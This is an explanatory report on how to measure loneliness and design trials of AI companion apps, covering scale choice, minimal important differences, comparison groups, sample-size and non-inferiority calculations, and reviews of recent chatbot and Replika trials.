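In *Measuring loneliness*, Gosling, Colle and colleagues (2024) gave the long and short versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale to 1,742 French midwifery students. The two scores correlated at 0.675, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the short scale tracked depression and anxiety about as well as the long one. But the short scale did not reliably sort students into lonely and not lonely. It disagreed with the long scale too often at every cut-off the researchers tried, and the share of students counted as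 lonely varied widely with the cut-off. A company that advertises how many users are "no longer lonely" could therefore improve its figure just by choosing a different cut-off.

The De Jong scale has three statements about emotional loneliness, such as "I experience a general sense of emptiness", and three about social loneliness. People answer "yes", "more or less" or "no", but each answer scores either one point or zero. Kwok and colleagues explain that both "yes" and "more or less" earn a point on a negatively worded statement. A widow whose answer to the emptiness statement changes from "yes" to "more or less" therefore gets the same score on it as before.

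Most of these measures avoid the word "lonely" because many people are reluctant to apply it to themselves, though some people find a direct question about loneliness easier to understand. The UK's statistics office recommends asking the direct question together with the three short UCLA questions, according to the Campaign to End Loneliness. Alma Economics cautions that this combination was designed for national surveys and may not be sensitive enough to evaluate a programme.

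Questions about how often someone feels lonely can also miss how intense the feeling is and how long it lasts. A person who is desperately lonely every few weeks can score lower than someone who feels a brief pang most days. If an AI companion made those bad spells easier to bear without making them rarer, the UCLA scales might show no benefit.

AI companions create a further difficulty because the scales don't specify whether software counts as company. Someone who talks to Replika every night might answer that they hardly ever lack companionship, or might answer only about people. Either reading is reasonable, but if a trial's participants interpret the questions differently, researchers can't tell what a lower score means. Researchers could solve the problem by instructing participants to count only people, and then asking separately about the companion.

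Changing a scale makes results harder to compare. *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants* describes a 28-day study of older adults that used eight UCLA loneliness questions with five possible answers each. The researchers added up the answers and divided by 20, the number of questions on the full scale, so the highest possible score was 2. This makes the results difficult to compare with those of any other loneliness study.

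### Relief after a chat and usual loneliness

Momentary ratings, like those in Julian De Freitas's experiments with chatbots, ask how lonely a person feels now. They are the right measure for a claim of relief in the moment. But usual loneliness also depends on the rest of the day, so the duration of the relief matters as much as its size:

change in the day's average = relief × hours it lasts ÷ waking hours

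Suppose a chat lowers someone's loneliness from 60 to 50 on a 100-point scale, and the relief lasts an hour. Their average loneliness over 16 waking hours falls by 10 × 1 ÷ 16, or about 0.6 points. If the relief lasted all day, the average would fall by 10 points. Ratings taken immediately before and after the chat would differ by 10 points in both cases.

This calculation also assumes that the chat has no effect on the other 15 hours. The chat might encourage the person to ring a friend, or it might replace an evening out. The chatbot users in the French trial enjoyed their chats but ended up lonelier than the comparison group. Some of the relief would probably have come without the chat, because people tend to open a companion app when they feel particularly lonely.

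Chronic loneliness and loneliness brought on by a particular situation can also relate differently to behaviour. *Opposing Association of Situational and Chronic Loneliness with Interpersonal Distance* measured chronic loneliness with the full UCLA scale and asked separately whether people had become lonelier during the pandemic. The two had opposite associations with the distance people keep from others. A product that relieves one may have no effect on the other.

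Mood can distort the longer scales too. Many don't specify a period, so someone who has just had a pleasant chat may answer with it in mind. Alma Economics' experts recommended asking about a fixed period, such as the past week or month, and following people for at least three to four months after a programme. Researchers studying an AI companion should also avoid sending the questionnaire inside the app at the end of a conversation.

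### Why two scales can disagree

Kahlon and colleagues think their two scales gave different results because the UCLA questions mainly ask about feelings, while the De Jong statements ask more about how people judge their relationships. The Texas callers aimed to make people feel better, not to change how they thought, so an effect on the UCLA scale alone would make sense.

Tang and colleagues found similarly puzzling results in HEAL-HOA. After 12 months, the mindfulness group had a small advantage over the befriended group on the UCLA scale but no clear advantage on the De Jong scale. They suggest the UCLA scale captures current feelings, whereas the De Jong scale captures a general view that changes more slowly. However, other researchers often use the UCLA scale because they consider it a measure of chronic loneliness.

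Neither explanation is fully convincing, since a "general sense of emptiness" is also a feeling. The De Jong scoring may matter just as much, because moving from "yes" to "more or less" doesn't change the score. The Texas participants also had less room to improve on that scale, because they started at about 2.4 out of 6.

The two Texas results are also both consistent with a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The confidence interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.74 standard deviations on the UCLA scale and −0.11 to 0.43 on the De Jong scale. Only the UCLA result was statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that the calls affected one kind of loneliness and not the other.

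In a small trial with 60 psychiatric inpatients, the choice of measure affected which group improved most. *A pilot randomized controlled trial* (2025) reports that loneliness on a short UCLA scale improved most among patients who had therapy-dog visits, but loneliness on an analogue scale, where people mark a point along a line, improved most in a comparison group. Researchers who can pick a scale after seeing the results can choose which group appears to have improved most, so they need to name their main loneliness scale beforehand. If they name two, they should require stronger evidence on each, as Kahlon and colleagues did by halving the usual 5% significance threshold.

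### The smallest change that matters

A large enough trial can detect a difference too small for anyone to notice. The minimal important difference is the smallest change on a scale that is meaningful to the person. Researchers can estimate it by asking people, some months after a first measurement, whether they feel less lonely than before. If those who answer "a little less" have improved by 4 points on average and those who answer "about the same" have improved by 1, the minimal important difference is about 3. Researchers sometimes use a fraction of the standard deviation instead, which is quicker but doesn't involve asking people what matters to them.

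Kahlon and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no threshold for meaningful change existed for either of their scales. Kwok and colleagues wrote the same in June 2024, in their report on the first three months of the HEAL-HOA trial. Yet in the 12-month report on the same trial, Tang and colleagues use a threshold of 2.86 points on the full UCLA scale and call it "prespecified".

The HEAL-HOA team doesn't explain how anyone arrived at the threshold of 2.86. It cites *Study protocol of a sequential, multiple assignment, randomised trial* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, August 2024), which is the plan for a different trial. HEAL-HOA had finished collecting data that April, so the citation doesn't show that the team chose the threshold before its own trial. The other trial was to give 244 lonely older people four weeks of phone sessions, followed by booster sessions for those who responded and further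 treatment for those who didn't. That design needs a cut-off for who has responded, but a cut-off that is useful for choosing someone's next treatment isn't necessarily the smallest change the person would care about.

The number resembles a threshold in a study of online therapy, *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, which counts a fall of 2.73 to 2.92 points as a reliable improvement, depending on the groups compared. But that study used a nine-question UCLA scale running from 9 to 36, so its threshold would not apply to a scale running from 20 to 80. There is no evidence that the Hong Kong team took its figure from that study.

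Reliable improvement is also a different idea from important improvement. It means a change too large to be explained by the random error in a person's answers:

reliable change = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

Reliability is 1 for a scale with no random error. Gosling and colleagues found a reliability of 0.93 for the full UCLA scale among French students, though it may be different for older people in Hong Kong. The standard deviation at the start of HEAL-HOA was about 7.2 points, so a reliable change is 1.96 × 7.2 × √0.14, or about 5.3 points. A person whose score falls by 2.86 points may just have answered a little differently that day.

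The threshold is more useful for judging averages, where much of the random error cancels out. After 12 months, the behavioural activation group scored 0.73 points lower than the befriended group, about a quarter of the 2.86-point threshold. The confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.29, so even its upper end was less than half the threshold. The difference was therefore detectable but, by the trial's own standard, too small to matter to a typical participant.

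Given the spread of scores in HEAL-HOA, the 2.86-point threshold is a standardised effect of about 0.4. The effect of 0.48 in Texas would exceed that, but the average benefit of 0.18 that Siette and colleagues found for befriending, across outcomes of all kinds, would fall well short. These comparisons depend on the threshold being right, and nobody has yet shown that lonely people notice a change of 2.86 points but not one of 2.

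An average also doesn't show how improvement was distributed. A difference of 0.73 could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that a quarter of participants improved by about 3 points and the rest not at all. To investigate this, researchers can compare the share of people in each group who improved by at least the threshold. If 40% of people with an AI companion improved that much and 30% of people without one did, the companion produced roughly one extra improvement for every ten users.

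### Why results among improvers mislead

Tang and colleagues compared the groups using only the participants whose scores had fallen by at least 2.86 points. They describe the resulting standardised effects, 0.35 for behavioural activation and 0.43 for mindfulness, as "moderate and clinically meaningful". Among all participants, both effects were 0.11.

The larger figures don't estimate what the programmes did. Randomisation makes whole groups alike at the start, but improvement happens afterwards, and different kinds of people may improve in each group. An invented example shows how far wrong the result can go. Suppose 100 people receive befriending and 100 receive a new programme:

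- With befriending, 50 people improve by 4 points and 50 don't change, so the average improvement is 2 points.
- With the new programme, 20 people improve by 8 points and 80 don't change, so the average improvement is 1.6 points.

Befriending had a greater average benefit than the new programme and helped more people. Comparing only the people who improved puts the new programme 4 points ahead, because it leaves out the 80 people who gained nothing.

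Passing the threshold doesn't show that a programme caused the improvement. In HEAL-HOA, the befriended group's average loneliness score fell by about 2.8 points over the year, close to the threshold, while Hong Kong was lifting its Covid restrictions. Many participants would probably have counted as improvers regardless of which calls they received. An AI companion company could make the same mistake by reporting results only for users who "benefited", or only for those who kept their subscription.

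### Other outcomes that belong in a trial

A trial of an AI companion should measure depression and anxiety as well as loneliness, because a product can affect one without the others. *Older adults can re-appraise loneliness using a social connectivity app* reports that an app reduced depression but had no significant effect on loneliness or anxiety. Measuring all three can also reveal harm, since a user could feel less lonely while becoming more depressed.

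The usual questionnaires for depression and anxiety ask about specific symptoms. The nine-question PHQ-9 for depression is scored from 0 to 27, and the seven-question GAD-7 for anxiety from 0 to 21. A low starting score limits how much improvement can be measured. HEAL-HOA excluded people with psychiatric disorders, and its groups began with average depression scores between 2.0 and 2.6, so those scores had little room to improve, though they could have worsened.

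Measuring life satisfaction shows whether any relief from loneliness carries over into how people see their lives as a whole. On a common scale, people rate their agreement with five statements, for a total score from 5 to 35. Perceived support, measured on a scale from 12 to 84, is the help people feel they can get from family, friends and a significant other. It matters because a person may have few contacts and still feel well supported.

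Studies need to measure the number of contacts separately, because an AI companion could make people feel supported while they see less of their friends. The six-question Lubben scale, which runs from 0 to 30, covers relatives and friends. In HEAL-HOA, people taught behavioural activation or mindfulness scored about one point higher after six months than those in befriending. Tang and colleagues estimate that this difference accounted for 13.5% of behavioural activation's advantage over befriending in reducing loneliness at 12 months, and 18% of mindfulness's. The intervals around these estimates only just exclude zero, but the estimates fit the idea that more contact with people is one way to reduce loneliness.

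All of this is practical to measure. The full UCLA scale, a direct question and one short questionnaire for each of the other five outcomes come to about 60 questions. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Study Protocol*, plan to measure loneliness and all five outcomes six times in a new Hong Kong trial of 1,344 older people, with the last round two years after the programme ends. Charities that rely on volunteers may need a shorter list, but companies that can send questionnaires automatically have less reason to leave outcomes out.

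Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. With six independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, a product that does nothing has a 26% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them. The real figure is lower because these outcomes tend to rise and fall together, but researchers should still choose one main outcome in advance and report all the others, including those that did not improve.

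### Satisfaction, app ratings and time spent

People can be very satisfied with a service that has changed little for them. In Texas, satisfaction with the calls averaged 4.52 out of 5, and 88% of those who answered were somewhat or very satisfied. The researchers could ask only people who had received calls, so there is no comparison figure, and those who dropped out did not answer. The satisfaction score also doesn't help decide which of the two loneliness scales to trust.

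App-store ratings have the same problem, and it is worse. High ratings show only that some people enjoy a product, because reviewers are self-selected, usually don't report how lonely they were before, and may be rating the price or the voice quality.

Time spent in the app is even harder to interpret. A user may talk to a companion for three hours a day because it helps, because they are getting lonelier, or because they find it hard to stop. If a widower makes friends at a bowls club and deletes the app, his usage falls to zero just as he becomes less lonely. Time spent is a useful record of how much of the product people received, like the number of calls in a befriending trial, but it doesn't show whether the product worked.

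### Scoring loneliness from chat text

AI companion companies often have written records of their users' messages, and software can score these for signs of loneliness. Scoring them could track day-to-day changes without questionnaires and include people who ignore surveys. It also avoids the awkwardness of asking about loneliness. Alma Economics mentions a large programme that stopped measuring loneliness because its volunteers were so uncomfortable with the questions. Some users may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from an interviewer.

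However, the score is based on what people write, which the companion influences. If a company changed its chatbot to steer conversations away from sad subjects, users would write fewer lonely messages without necessarily feeling less lonely. Users who stop chatting disappear from the data whether they have recovered or given up. Chat text also can't replace a questionnaire in a trial that compares a companion with no companion, because the comparison group writes no messages to score.

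Before relying on such scores, researchers would need to give the same users an established scale several times and check that the two measures change together. They would also need the users' consent, since people who confide in an app that promises privacy may not expect the company to analyse their messages for an advertising claim.

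## Comparison groups, trial size and the claim to match a person

The marketing claims a trial can support depend on what its comparison group does. The trial also needs enough participants to detect an effect of realistic size. A claim to match human company usually needs far more participants and a different statistical test.

### Which comparison suits which claim

The table shows what each comparison group can test, assuming that the trial is large enough and follows people for long enough.

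| Comparison group | Relief in the moment | Lasting fall in loneliness | As good as a person | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Yes, but probably too favourably | Only until the wait ends, and probably too favourably | No | Only until the wait ends |
| Life as usual | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Journal writing or a game | Yes, beyond the effect of a daily activity | Yes, beyond the effect of a daily activity | No | Only harms that the other activity doesn't share |
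| General assistant | Only whether companion features add relief | Only whether companion features add a benefit | No | Only whether companion features add harm |
| Human stranger | Only relative to the stranger | Only relative to the stranger | Yes, for a stranger | Only relative to the stranger |
| Trained befriender | Only relative to befriending | Only relative to befriending | Yes, for a befriender | Only relative to befriending |

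A waiting-list comparison group is easy to organise because everyone gets the product eventually, but it tends to make the product look better than it is. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* reports larger effects when therapy was compared with a waiting list than when it was compared with usual care. People on waiting lists also improved less than people in usual care, perhaps because they put off tackling their problems until treatment began. People waiting for an AI companion might likewise put off other ways of easing their loneliness, such as joining a choir.

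App companies also have no obvious reason to make people wait. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps*, a trial of two apps popular in Norway, uses a placebo app instead of a waiting list, partly because software rarely runs out of capacity.

Weak comparisons are common in research on mental health apps. Of the 110 studies in *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps*, 64 used only a passive comparison such as a waiting list or no treatment. The choice of comparison may well affect the results. In *Assessing Patient Adherence to and Engagement With Digital Interventions for Depression*, all nine trials with only a waiting list found a benefit on at least one outcome, compared with four of the six that gave the comparison group an active alternative. These numbers are small, and the trials differed in other ways.

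A comparison group that carries on as usual provides a better test of a lasting fall in loneliness, because most people would do the same without the product. Fréget, Reshef and Senik used this comparison in the French trial they report in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*. They asked the other participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, so the trial tested a habit rather than a particular companion app.

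A comparison group that carries on as usual should answer the same questionnaires on the same days as the users. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas's team asked the comparison group only to rate their loneliness each day. The group's average rating fell from 37.1 on the second day to 33.1 on the fifth, on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that participants may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring.

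That comparison group spent under two minutes a day on the study, while the chatbot group spent about 20. An attention control makes the time more equal by giving people something else to do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some participants to use Replika for 21 days and others to play New York Times word games. The games offer a routine and a distraction but no conversation, so the difference between the groups shows what conversation adds. Journal writing can serve the same purpose if it takes as long as the chats. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which students in the journal group wrote only one sentence a day.

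A general assistant is the right comparison for a paid AI companion, because if lonely people felt just as good after talking to the assistant, the companion's design would add nothing. De Freitas's team built three chatbots on the same language model: a companion, a general assistant that gave no emotional responses, and a chatbot that could only convert units, do arithmetic and correct grammar.

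To test a claim that an app matches a person, a trial must compare the app with people, and it matters who those people are. The students in the UBC experiment texted another first-year student, who might have become a friend. De Freitas's participants chatted for 15 minutes with another online worker. Neither comparison partner was a trained befriender who rings every week. A company whose app matched an anonymous stranger could truthfully say so, but not that it matched a befriender or a friend.

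### Expectations and blinding

In many drug trials, the comparison group takes an identical pill with no active ingredient, so participants don't know who is getting the drug. This is called blinding. Researchers can't blind people to whether they have spent a month talking to Replika, and those who expect it to help may report less loneliness for that reason alone.

Describing something as AI can change how people rate it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), some participants read a placebo description saying that an AI was using their webcam to adjust the difficulty of a word puzzle. They rated their own performance more highly but didn't make significantly fewer errors. Loneliness scores are also self-ratings, so they are open to the same effect. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* cites an analysis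 in which trials without adequate blinding found effects 13% larger on average, with more bias in subjective outcomes such as mood.

To measure expectations, De Freitas's team asked one group to imagine chatting with the companion for 15 minutes a day and predict their loneliness before and after each chat. They predicted an average fall of 4.4 points, while people who did chat reported a fall of 5.9. Expectations alone could explain much of the reported relief, though the experiment doesn't show that they did. The larger fall among people who chatted is some evidence that the chats themselves also helped.

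Expectations can also lower how close people feel to a companion. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students exchanged answers to personal questions with a partner. A person or an AI had written the partner's answers in advance, and the researchers varied whether they told students the partner was a person or an AI. Students felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI than to one they believed was a person, averaging 3.72 compared with 4.17 on a nine-point scale, regardless of who had written the answers.

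That experiment shows how much deception a blinded comparison requires. The exchange lasted about 15 minutes, and the partner never had to respond to anything a student wrote. When De Freitas's team disguised a chatbot as a person in live conversation, only 37% of participants believed it. The researchers analysed only those 32 people, which undermines the randomisation because participants who had better conversations may have been more likely to believe. Today's chatbots might fool more people, but deceiving lonely participants for months would be hard to justify. It would also test the wrong product, since customers know they are talking to software and their reaction to that is part of what they pay for.

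Researchers can still reduce the problem by asking everyone, before assigning them to groups, how much they expect each option to help, and by choosing a comparison that sounds equally promising. They can also conceal what they hope to find. In HEAL-HOA, participants knew which programme they were in but not what the others contained or what the Tang team expected. In Texas, Kahlon and colleagues told everyone beforehand that they would get either four weeks of calls or no calls, so the comparison group knew that others were getting calls.

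### How many people a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the standardised effect the trial should be able to detect. The random error in the difference between two groups is about √(2 ÷ *n*) standard deviations. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times this error. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of trials would miss it by chance. If it were 2.8 times the error (1.96 + 0.84), 80% of trials would detect it.

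Halving the effect quadruples the number of participants a trial needs. To allow for dropout, researchers divide *n* by the share of participants they expect to remain, which gives the number to recruit. The table applies the formula to three effects from befriending research, and the last column uses the 60.7% dropout from HEAL-HOA.

| Effect to detect | Where it comes from | People per group | With 20% dropout | With 60.7% dropout |
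|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Frequent calls compared with no calls in Texas | 69 | 87 | 176 |
| 0.18 | Average benefit of befriending across outcomes of all kinds | 484 | 605 | 1,232 |
| 0.11 | Taught skills compared with befriending in Hong Kong | 1,296 | 1,620 | 3,298 |

A company that planned its trial around the Texas effect would be taking a large risk. If its companion's true effect were 0.18, a trial with 69 people per group would have only an 18% chance of detecting it. The measured effect would have to be at least 0.33, nearly twice the true effect, to be statistically significant, so small trials that succeed tend to overestimate the effect.

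Adjusting for people's starting scores reduces the number of participants a trial needs. If starting and final scores have a correlation of *r*, the required number falls from *n* to *n* × (1 − *r*²). With the correlation of 0.6 that Kahlon and colleagues assumed, a trial would need about 310 people per group instead of 484.

Dropout is hard to predict. Tang and colleagues planned for 322 people per group and 10% dropout over six months, far less than they had lost by 12 months. Recruiting more people replaces the participants lost but doesn't correct the bias that arises when different kinds of people leave each group. In the week-long chatbot experiment, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the group that only answered questions.

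### No significant difference is not equivalence

When a trial finds no significant difference between an AI companion and a person, the two may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. De Freitas's team concluded that a chatbot reduced loneliness "on par" with a person, and *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, repeats the phrase in its abstract. The comparison involved 54 people who talked to the chatbot and 46 who talked to a person.

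Loneliness fell by an average of 6.8 points with the chatbot and 7.1 with the person. The statistics in the working paper imply a wide confidence interval for the difference, from about 6 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 points in the person's, so a conversation with a person could have been roughly twice as effective. The researchers had not set a margin in advance for how similar the two results had to be.

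Equivalence requires such a margin in both directions, and the whole confidence interval must fit inside it. Kleinert and colleagues set limits of 0.35 standard deviations either way and found that human and AI partners increased closeness by nearly the same amount, with a difference of 0.05 (confidence interval −0.17 to 0.27). This supports a claim of equivalence, but only for closeness after a short written exchange. The same limits would be far too wide for comparing a companion with befriending, because befriending's average benefit is only 0.18 and doing nothing could count as equivalent to it.

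### Non-inferiority with numbers

A company may only want to show that its companion is non-inferior to a person, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to set the margin. Researchers first take the smallest plausible benefit of the existing treatment, which is the lower end of its confidence interval against placebo or no treatment. They then decide how much of that benefit the new treatment has to keep.

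In Texas, human calls reduced loneliness by 1.1 points more than no calls on the three-question UCLA scale, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.7. If a companion must keep at least half of the smallest plausible benefit, 0.5 points, it can do at most 0.25 points worse than the calls. That margin is equivalent to one person in four ending up one point lonelier with the companion than with the calls.

The standard deviation in Texas was about 2.3 points. If the companion and the calls are truly equally good, the trial needs

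*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2.3 ÷ 0.25)²

which comes to about 1,320 people per group, or 1,650 with 20% dropout. If the companion is actually 0.1 points worse, only 0.15 points of the margin are left, and the trial needs nearly 3,700 per group.

With 1,320 people per group, the confidence interval extends about 0.18 points on either side of the measured difference. If the companion group finishes 0.05 points lonelier, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.23, and the companion passes because the upper end is below 0.25. If it finishes 0.10 points lonelier, the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.28 and the companion fails, even though the two groups don't differ significantly.

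Passing the test would show only that the companion probably keeps at least half of the calls' smallest plausible benefit, which wouldn't justify advertising it as "as good as a human caller". FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely shows that two treatments are equivalent. *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* notes that half is the conventional share but that some researchers argue for more. Requiring the companion to keep 80% would reduce the margin to 0.1 points, and the trial would need about 8,300 people per group.

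### When befriending itself is unproven

All of this assumes that the human befriending calls work. If they don't reduce loneliness in a particular trial, a useless companion will appear just as good. The FDA likewise notes that similar results for two drugs can mean that neither worked.

The five befriending trials that measured loneliness found an average benefit close to zero, with an interval that includes zero. Befriending therefore has no proven benefit on loneliness for a companion to preserve, so there is no valid margin. The De Jong result in Texas has the same problem. A company could get a margin only by choosing the most favourable scale from the most favourable trial, which took place in the first summer of the pandemic.

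Poor befriending would also make the companion look better. If some people in the befriending group never met their volunteer, as happened in the London trial, any advantage that group had over the companion group would shrink. Flaws in how a trial is run usually make it harder to show that a product works, but in a non-inferiority trial they can produce a false success.

The solution is a third group that gets neither the companion nor a befriender. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Union's medicines regulator, calls this the best design scientifically. Researchers can then check that befriending works better than nothing before measuring how close the companion comes to it. The draft recommends against omitting a placebo group where trials can't reliably detect real differences. Withholding an effective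 treatment can be unethical, but the draft allows a temporary delay if it does no lasting harm. A delay in befriending, for which many people already have to wait, may often meet that condition.

### Why large trials are feasible for software

App companies have much less excuse than charities for not running trials with thousands of participants, because adding another thousand people costs them little and the app can send out the questionnaires. By the formula above, a trial as large as the French one, with 12,365 people, could detect an effect of about 0.05 if nobody dropped out. That is far smaller than the average effect of befriending. But biased answers and uneven dropout can distort a large trial as much as a small one.

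Safety claims particularly need large trials, because serious harms may be rare. If 1% of people would have a serious crisis during the trial even without the companion, a company needs about 1,550 people per group to rule out that its companion doubles that rate. If the rate without the companion is one in 1,000, it needs about 15,700 per group.

In a trial comparing an AI companion with befriending, the befriending takes the most resources. The Texas callers each called an average of 7.5 people, so 1,320 befriended participants would need 176 callers, far more than the charity in the PLINY trial could recruit. Researchers can reduce the number of callers by assigning three people to the companion for every one they assign to a befriender. For the same precision, the trial would then need 2,640 companion users, 880 befriended people and about 120 callers.

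## Randomised trials of AI companions

In randomised trials, people feel less lonely just after talking to an AI companion. There is much less evidence that they are any less lonely two or three weeks later. A Japanese trial found that participants' usual loneliness fell over four weeks, but human operators wrote the robot's replies.

### Relief after a chat

The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the moment comes from Julian De Freitas's experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which Harvard Business School partly funded. His team paid American adults, who did not have to be lonely to take part, to text its own chatbot, Jessie, for 15 minutes. Participants answered three UCLA loneliness questions about how they felt at that moment, on a 100-point scale.

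The experiment that compared the chatbot Jessie with a human stranger was too small to show that the two were equally good. It also had groups that watched YouTube or did nothing. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who chatted with Jessie and by 3.1 points among those who watched YouTube. De Freitas's team concludes that the chatbot worked better than YouTube, but the reported statistics imply an interval for the difference from about 1 point in YouTube's favour to 8 points in Jessie's.

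The people assigned to do nothing had to spend 15 minutes without a device, a pet or anyone to talk to, and they became 4.9 points lonelier. Chatbot users did 11.7 points better than this group on loneliness, but about two fifths of that difference came from the do-nothing group becoming lonelier. The YouTube group is a fairer comparison, because most lonely people at home can at least watch a video. The team excluded 305 of the 601 people it recruited because they failed comprehension checks. Most of those excluded had misread a question about what the survey asked them, and the results were similar when everyone excluded was counted.

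Later experiments were larger and give firmer results. In May 2024 the team randomly assigned 1,381 people to its companion, general assistant or task-only chatbot. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the task-only chatbot. The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did (interval about 4.4 to 8.9), or 0.38 standard deviations. All three ran on GPT-4, so this is good evidence that the way a chatbot talks to people affects how much it reduces loneliness.

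Asking people about loneliness before a chat might make them look for an improvement afterwards, so the team ran another experiment, with 713 people, and asked only at the end. Loneliness averaged 25.6 with the companion and 36.9 with the limited chatbot (interval for the difference about 7 to 15 points). Asking beforehand therefore doesn't explain the relief. Some of the gap may instead reflect annoyance at spending 15 minutes with software that wouldn't chat.

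De Freitas's team thinks companions relieve loneliness mainly because users feel heard, meaning understood and treated with care. Participants in the May 2024 comparison rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In the team's statistical model, feeling heard accounts for about 6 points of the 6.6-point difference in loneliness between the companion and the assistant.

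It is plausible that feeling heard reduces loneliness, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The team randomised the type of chatbot, not how heard participants felt. Participants rated both their loneliness and how heard they felt after the chat, so people who already felt less lonely may have judged the chatbot more kindly. The companion also had a human name, while the other two chatbots labelled every message as AI-generated. A stricter test would change only how much understanding the replies expressed.

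### A week of daily chats

The week-long experiment tested whether the relief continues with repeated use. The final analysis included 314 people who chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day and 362 who only rated their loneliness. In this experiment, Jessie could remember earlier conversations. Users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each later day.

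After chatting, users were about 5.5 points less lonely than the comparison group, with an implied interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. That difference is about 0.18 standard deviations, which matches befriending's average benefit across all types of outcome. But befriending trials usually measured outcomes after weeks or months of visits or calls, whereas this trial measured loneliness minutes after the chat ended.

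The relief seems to have faded by the next day. Chatbot users' loneliness before their chats averaged 36.6, which was about the same as the comparison group's on the second day and higher by the fifth. This comparison is rough because the 36.6 includes the first day, before anyone had chatted. But if the chats had reduced usual loneliness, users should have started each new chat less lonely than the comparison group. If the relief from each chat lasted an hour, it would lower a person's average loneliness over 16 waking hours by only about 0.4 points.

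De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, also notes that the benefits did not accumulate from one session to the next and describes them as "acute rather than durable relief". The experiment therefore supports advertising that a chat can make people feel less lonely for a while, but not that it makes them lastingly less lonely.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

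*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a trial that measured usual loneliness directly in 296 first-term students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each student texted a chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. They completed the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15. Li and four colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026.

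Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student, and by about 2% both among those who texted a chatbot named Sam and among those who wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either kind of partner, so a lack of interest in the chatbot doesn't explain the result. But UBC News reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal.

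The trial was too small to rule out a small effect of Sam on loneliness. With about 100 students per group, the interval around a difference between two groups extends 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations on either side, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit or a harm of 0.18. It does show that two weeks of texting can reduce loneliness in these students, and that an attentive chatbot didn't produce a clear reduction under the same conditions.

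Being human was not the only advantage the human partners had over the chatbot, Sam. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) points out that the pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. They were also in their first term at the same university, and one could invite the other to a study group. De Freitas also raises the face-to-face meeting, and questions whether Sam remembered earlier chats. Li says it did in an interview with Hepburn, *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, and adds that it could bring up something a student had mentioned three days before.

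Li's team also used a language model to rate the empathy in about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam showed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel less lonely. The results fit this explanation, but other differences between Sam and a student could also account for them. The results also complicate the theory that feeling heard is what relieves loneliness, since Sam was more attentive than the human partners but less effective at reducing loneliness. Feeling heard may still explain the short-term lift in mood.

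Texting another student could also lead to a friendship. The researchers left the chats open for another week, and 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's users. Over a third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details. A befriending service usually sets limits on the relationship and ends contact when the case closes, so a trained befriender might not have done as well as a fellow student. The trial is therefore more direct evidence for introducing new students to one another than for befriending.

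### Replika compared with word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University, tested Replika, a companion that people can download. They recruited 183 adults online, with an average age of 34, and assigned them to use Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. They earned $110 plus bonuses for regular use, and both groups kept to the routine an average of 6.6 days a week.

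The 155 people who finished the trial filled in the 20-question UCLA scale four times. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness at any point. They also didn't differ on an 18-question scale of social health, which covers things like belonging in a community and enjoying time with others. With 78 people using Replika and 77 playing games, the confidence interval around a difference would extend about 0.3 standard deviations either way. As in Li's trial, a small benefit or a small harm is still possible.

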